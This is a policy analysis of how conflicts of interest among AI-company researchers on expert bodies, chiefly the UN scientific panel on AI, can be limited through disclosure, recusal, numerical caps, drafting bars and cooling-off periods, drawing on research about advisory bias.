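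More than 45 civil society organisations, academics and experts warned the ITU in an open letter that AI governance would be less trusted and less effective without people who work to protect the public interest (European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, *Calling for meaningful civil society participation*, 2026). They called governments and industry "indispensable participants" and asked for more seats for civil society and academia, not for the removal of companies.

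If companies have too much influence on a policy commission, adding people with other interests is a sensible remedy, because members are there because of the organisations they lead. One stated aim of the AI for Good Global Commission is "forging the public-private commitments needed to fast-track solutions at scale". Benioff can promise Salesforce's money or staff, and Kagame can promise to change a policy in Rwanda. Everyone knows that Benioff has a commercial interest, so the other members can bargain with him on that basis.

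Balancing opposing interests works less well for a scientific assessment. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not depend on what companies or governments are willing to do. If a developer's employee understates the danger, a panel cannot correct the error simply by adding a campaigner who overstates it. A compromise between two biased opinions may be as wrong as either, so the members still have to examine the evidence and decide what it supports.

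The public may not distinguish between the two kinds of body. The UN Panel presented its first report in Geneva in the same week as the Commission's first meeting, and the ITU announced that Panel members would also speak at the summit where the Commission met. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is on the Commission, and its chief scientist is on the Panel. Common Dreams called the Commission "related" to the Panel. People who dislike seeing Benioff chair a UN body may therefore also trust the Panel less, even though he has no say over its findings.

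Some critics would distrust the Panel even without its company members. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, writes that the Panel's claims to independence "require further substantiation". But his main complaint is that the Panel warns about the power of a few companies while encouraging poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, which would require investment from those companies. He traces this outlook in UN documents back to 2019, long before Barral or any other member joined the Panel.

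## Whether disclosure, recusal and separate roles limit influence

The Kellogg's experiments suggest that safeguards do little to gain the trust of a suspicious public. Safeguards may still be worth having if they keep company researchers from biasing an assessment's findings, though how well they do this varies. Making an engineer sell her shares, for example, does not reduce her loyalty to her colleagues.

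### Declarations of interest

A declaration of interests shows the organisers of an assessment what an expert might gain or lose from its findings. Most other safeguards depend on disclosure, because a chair who doesn't know that an author owns shares in Anthropic cannot ask her to leave a discussion of Anthropic's models. Disclosure fails if experts leave out their ties, as many social media researchers have done, or if there is no rule for what should happen once someone declares a tie.

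Bodies also differ in who may read the declarations. Tucker and colleagues describe the practice of the first three in the table.

| Body | Who sees the declarations | What an outsider can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU | Anyone, through a searchable database | Look up a named expert at any time |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | The organisation, which discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports | Object before the experts meet |
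| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | Nothing, except trust the committee |
| UN Panel | The UN, which requires disclosure but had published nothing by July 2026 | Nothing |

The EMA also restricts people's roles according to the interests they declare. Drug company employees cannot sit on the agency's scientific committees, though they may sometimes appear as expert witnesses, who only give information and answer questions. The WHO's method lets people object before a meeting, when the organisers can still replace a participant, rather than after the report is published, when an objection can only discredit it.

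Experts may disclose more when their interests are reviewed confidentially, as at the IPCC, than when they are published. An expert might tell a committee about her husband's shares but refuse to list them on a public website. If a newspaper then alleges a conflict of interest, however, the committee cannot easily respond without revealing what she disclosed.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN to follow the EMA and publish itemised declarations for each Panel member, partly because the Panel itself warns about concentrated power. The EU Scientific Panel already does this, and the European Commission requires that panel's experts to update their declarations whenever their circumstances change.

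### Can disclosure make advice worse?

In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, disclosure made advisers more biased. Some of the roughly 150 students who took part estimated how much money was in several jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate answers. The rest acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and suggested a figure for each one. The researchers paid some advisers when the other students' estimates were accurate and others when those estimates were high. Only some of the students whose advisers profited from high estimates knew about the arrangement.

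| What advisers earned money for | Average suggestion | Average estimate by the student advised |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough, so their estimates were slightly higher than without disclosure and they earned less. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may feel free to do so because they have given fair warning.

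The effect is probably weaker on an assessment panel than in this experiment. Panel members can read the study a colleague is describing, whereas the people being advised in the experiment had no other way to check the jar. Panel members also work together for years, and one who exaggerates will lose the others' respect.

Later research suggests that disclosure can help when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that the prospect of disclosing a conflict led many such advisers to avoid it, and their advice became less biased. A panel member can likewise sell shares or give up a consultancy, but a company employee can't remove her main conflict without leaving her job, so this benefit mostly doesn't apply to her.

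Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. This suggests that a secretariat should circulate written declarations before a meeting, because colleagues may find it awkward to disagree with an engineer who announces her own conflict in the meeting.

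Even experienced readers may not know how to use a declaration of interests. In a randomised trial that Leslie John and colleagues published in 2019, a medical journal gave some of its peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures and withheld them from others. Across more than 3,000 reviews, the two groups rated the papers' quality almost identically. The reviewers might have judged correctly that the conflicts had not harmed these papers, but the result gives little support to the hope that readers will correct for bias themselves.

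### Recusal

Recusal goes further than disclosure because the expert takes no part in the decision that affects her most. The EU panel builds recusal into how work is assigned. Under the European Commission's rules, officials consider possible conflicts before they choose the rapporteur and contributors for a task, so a former OpenAI employee might never be assigned work about OpenAI. The AI Office can also dismiss an expert who hides an interest.

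Without such a procedure, people rarely step aside. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of drug advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2004. About 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% recused themselves. The FDA's rules at the time allowed many people with conflicts to vote.

Lurie and colleagues also recalculated the votes without everyone who had a conflict of interest. Support for the drugs would have fallen somewhat, but the majority would have been the same at every meeting. This suggests that a few conflicted votes seldom change a majority decision. The recalculation does not show how much those members influenced the others during the discussion.

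In a study of FDA committee votes from 1997 to 2011, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval voted in that company's favour about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no noticeable bias towards it. An employee of one AI developer more closely resembles the members with ties to a single company, although the members in the study were mostly consultants, researchers and investors.

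Recusal is hardest to apply to findings about the whole industry, because it would remove every company researcher. It may also come too late. For example, if a member from Google DeepMind helped choose the studies for a chapter in March, her choice would still stand after she recused herself from a vote in June.

### Limits on numbers

A cap on company researchers is meant to keep them from outvoting or outtalking everyone else. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), the Oxford Martin plan for the UN, proposes a limit of three in a working group of 15 to 20. The cap's effect depends on which seats the company researchers hold.

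In a hypothetical panel of forty, each member estimates the chance that a new type of model will cause serious harm. Thirty-six say 50%, which is correct. The other four, who work for AI companies, say 30%, which is 20 percentage points too low. The average is 48%, so the company members have lowered it by only two points.

Suppose a working group of six writes the chapter, and two of its members work for AI companies. The group's average estimate is then 43.3%, about 6.7 points too low. In general, the average moves by the size of the bias multiplied by the share of the group that has it.

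| Group | Members with the 20-point bias | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole panel of 40 | 4 | 2 points |
| Working group of 20 | 3 | 3 points |
| Working group of 15 | 3 | 4 points |
| Working group of 6 | 2 | 6.7 points |

The effect grows if the company members persuade anyone. If the other four members of the group of six each moved a quarter of the way towards them, from 50% to 45%, the group's average would fall to 40%. The numbers are made up, and real company researchers may be biased in the other direction or not at all. But a group of six is realistic, because the UN Panel split its 40 members into seven working groups, which makes just under six each if every member joined one.

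Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel's members had ranked the groups and picked the one where they could contribute most, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing on the Independent*, 2026). This makes sensible use of their knowledge, but it could put several company researchers in the group that writes about frontier models and none in the group on children. The Panel's July report does not show who sat in which group.

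Bengio said that all Panel members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, which is a partial remedy. But most members already had two or three meetings a week, so many probably had little time to check another group's work.

### Who can block a sentence

Panels usually argue over wording rather than average their members' estimates, and the rule for settling those arguments can matter more than how many company researchers are present. Suppose a panel wants to write that serious harm is "as likely as not". If every member must agree, one person who believes the chance is 30% can block the sentence, whether she is one of six or one of forty.

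A two-thirds majority rule makes it harder to block a sentence. In a panel of 40, blocking takes 14 members, so the four company members would need ten allies. In the working group of six, it takes three, so the two company members would need only one ally. Reporting the median estimate would protect the panel even better in this example, because the median is 50% in both groups.

Morse and colleagues proposed capping the number of industry-linked experts but wanted the working groups to decide by consensus. A strict consensus rule would weaken the cap by letting a single company researcher hold up a finding. Their proposed norm of including every credible position reduces this risk, because the group could publish the researcher's view alongside the majority's instead of arguing until one side gave in.

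Bengio told the General Assembly that no member of the UN Panel could veto the majority's view. Before publication, each member could read the whole report and have a disagreement recorded at the end, but nobody recorded one. This is a good rule, but it applies at the final stage. If drafters soften a sentence earlier to keep everyone's agreement, members can influence the report without a veto. Ressa told the same meeting that getting 40 scientists to agree meant building "toward the center", and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". There is no evidence that company members caused any of the softening.

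Counting company researchers on a membership list is a poor way to estimate their influence. Four of them on a panel of forty may have very little influence if others write the draft and the panel decides by majority, while two could have a lot in a small drafting group that needs everyone's consent.

### A bar on chairing or drafting

Barring company researchers from drafting directly addresses the problem in the invented example, because whoever writes the first version sets the default and everyone else has to argue for a change. IARC applies such a bar to its Invited Specialists. Morse and colleagues proposed another version, in which a separate expert committee would write the annual report. The committee would exclude current company employees and well-paid consultants but admit former employees.

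The bar on company researchers also has to cover roles with modest titles. Each of the UN Panel's working groups had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule and circulated drafts. Bengio said that this gave the facilitators no extra say. A separate editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent editorial decisions. Any member could attend its weekly meetings, but it probably had more influence over the wording than the facilitators did, because changes made shortly before a deadline get less scrutiny. Keeping company researchers out of both roles would still leave the Panel plenty of people to choose from, since 34 of its 40 members do not hold posts at companies that build or sell AI.

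A ban on drafting has greater drawbacks. If two of six members cannot write, each of the other four has 50% more work. Those four may also understand the subject least, in which case they will depend on the company researchers' explanations and could repeat the researchers' opinions in slightly different words.

### Published comments and replies

Publishing each reviewer's comment with the writers' reply lets readers see whether companies have softened the text.

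Publishing and answering every review comment takes a lot of work. For the first part of its latest assessment, the IPCC's 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments, an average of more than 300 each. That would be too much work for an annual AI report. But the Safety Report's writers already read comments from 18 companies, and publishing only those, with a short reply to each, would take much less.

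Publishing review comments can also make the review worse. A company's safety researcher may write less frankly if lawyers have to approve every comment before it becomes public. She can also phone a writer she knows, and the published record won't show the call. Requiring writers to log substantial conversations with company staff would help, but this relies on the writers' honesty and memory.

### Cooling-off periods and shares

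A cooling-off period covers people who have recently left a company or are about to join one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) restricts experts for three years after many kinds of industry work. This gives old loyalties time to fade and makes it harder for someone to leave a company and immediately join a panel as an independent expert.

At the rate the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, the length of software tasks AI agents can complete would double between five and nine times during a three-year wait before a former engineer could serve. After a wait of six months or a year, her knowledge would be more current, but she would also keep more of her friendships and financial ties.

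Jobs that members take after serving are easier to overlook, but a member who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid offending it now. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in 2016 that, of 26 cancer and blood drug reviewers who had left the FDA, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies, but they did not show that the reviewers had been lenient while at the agency. Banning members of an AI panel from joining a developer afterwards would mostly discourage younger experts, who have to think about their next job and often have the most up-to-date knowledge of AI models.

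To prevent direct financial conflicts, an assessment body can require members to sell any shares in AI developers before they join, or refuse to appoint people who hold more than a set amount. This may work well for former employees, because shares can be their largest remaining interest in the company. It does much less for current employees, who still receive a salary and may be given new shares every year.

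A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may find it difficult to sell them. Some developers are not listed on a stock exchange, so she may have to wait for the company to allow a sale. If her shares are worth millions and likely to rise, she may prefer to turn down a place on the panel. Recusing her from findings about the company would then be more realistic than requiring her to sell.

### The proposals for the UN Panel

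Most of these safeguards appear in some form in the five proposals that Tucker and colleagues published a week after the Panel's July 2026 report. The first three proposals are addressed to the Panel, and the last two to the UN's member states and secretariat.

1. Publish a method for reaching conclusions, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority views.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and replies to experts' comments.
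3. Present competing views where members disagree, and state how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal and balanced author teams.
5. Pool donations so that no government pays for a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

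The fourth proposal would do the most to limit company researchers' influence, because it is the only one that would require someone to respond to their conflicts of interest. The others would help readers notice influence after the fact, or protect the Panel from donors and the UN. The article discloses in a sentence or two that Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses just as briefly that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the Panel's donors.

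The Panel had at least partly met some of these demands before July. Bengio had described the right to record a dissent, but the only threshold he gave for consensus was a "sufficient majority". According to the July report, the three people who helped with editing and drafting answered to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. This is a modest version of the separation in the fifth proposal. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies still coordinates the secretariat.

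The Panel has said less about conflicts of interest. In June, the European Union asked how the Panel managed them in practice, given how many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that disclosures were "ongoing, not one time", and that the Panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could enter its meetings or see its documents. She said members who worried about undue influence raised it with one another. She did not mention recusal, shareholdings or publishing the declarations in that answer.

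The EU had asked how the Panel kept members' employers out of its deliberations. Keeping meetings secret helps, because a researcher from Meta may speak more freely if Meta cannot read the minutes. This secrecy conflicts with the demand from Tucker and colleagues for published records, but a published summary that gives the arguments without the speakers' names would mostly satisfy both aims. Declarations of interest do not raise this conflict, because publishing them reveals nothing about what anyone said.

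Since July, the Panel has published its brief on the Hugging Face breach and announced further consultations and briefs, but it does not appear to have published members' declarations or a conflict-of-interest policy. Ahmed reported in late September that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is a start, but the acknowledgement does not specify when members should step aside. The Panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, so the Panel has about seven months to adopt rules before the same questions arise about that report.

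### Which role needs which safeguard

Because full members can shape an assessment's conclusions, they need stricter rules than company reviewers do, provided that the writers are free to ignore the reviewers' comments.

| Safeguard | Full member from a company | Reviewer from a company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published declaration | Essential | Name, employer and role are usually enough | A few hours of paperwork, and some experts who refuse to publish their finances |
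| Recusal | Essential for findings about her employer and its close competitors | Unnecessary, since she decides nothing | The panel loses her when her knowledge is most relevant |
| Limit on numbers | Useful in each drafting group as well as the whole panel | Unnecessary | Some qualified candidates miss out |
| Bar on chairing or drafting | Essential for chapters on the safety of frontier models | Already part of the role | More writing for the other members |
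| Published comments and replies | Useful if she comments on other groups' chapters | Essential | Weeks of writers' time, and less candid comments |
| Cooling-off period | Relevant only before or after her employment | Unnecessary | Older knowledge, and fewer young experts |
| Sale of shares | Of limited use while she draws a salary | Unnecessary | Probably the most refusals |

The UN Panel could publish its members' interests almost at once because members already disclose them, although the UN might have to ask for consent from people who joined on other terms. Recusal needs a small committee that can decide quickly. Preferably, a majority of its members would have no ties to companies, because otherwise people with conflicts would help decide which conflicts require recusal.

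Each additional rule also makes the position less attractive. Ressa told the General Assembly that panel members had already spent far more time on the work than they expected. The EU pays its experts for tasks the AI Office requests, which makes it easier to ask them to give up a consultancy.

Suppose the safeguards together bar a full member from Google DeepMind from drafting the chapter on frontier safety, leading its working group or helping decide findings about Google and its competitors. On those subjects she would mostly explain things and answer questions, with little more power than an adviser. She could still take a full part in chapters on farming or languages, where her employer has less at stake.
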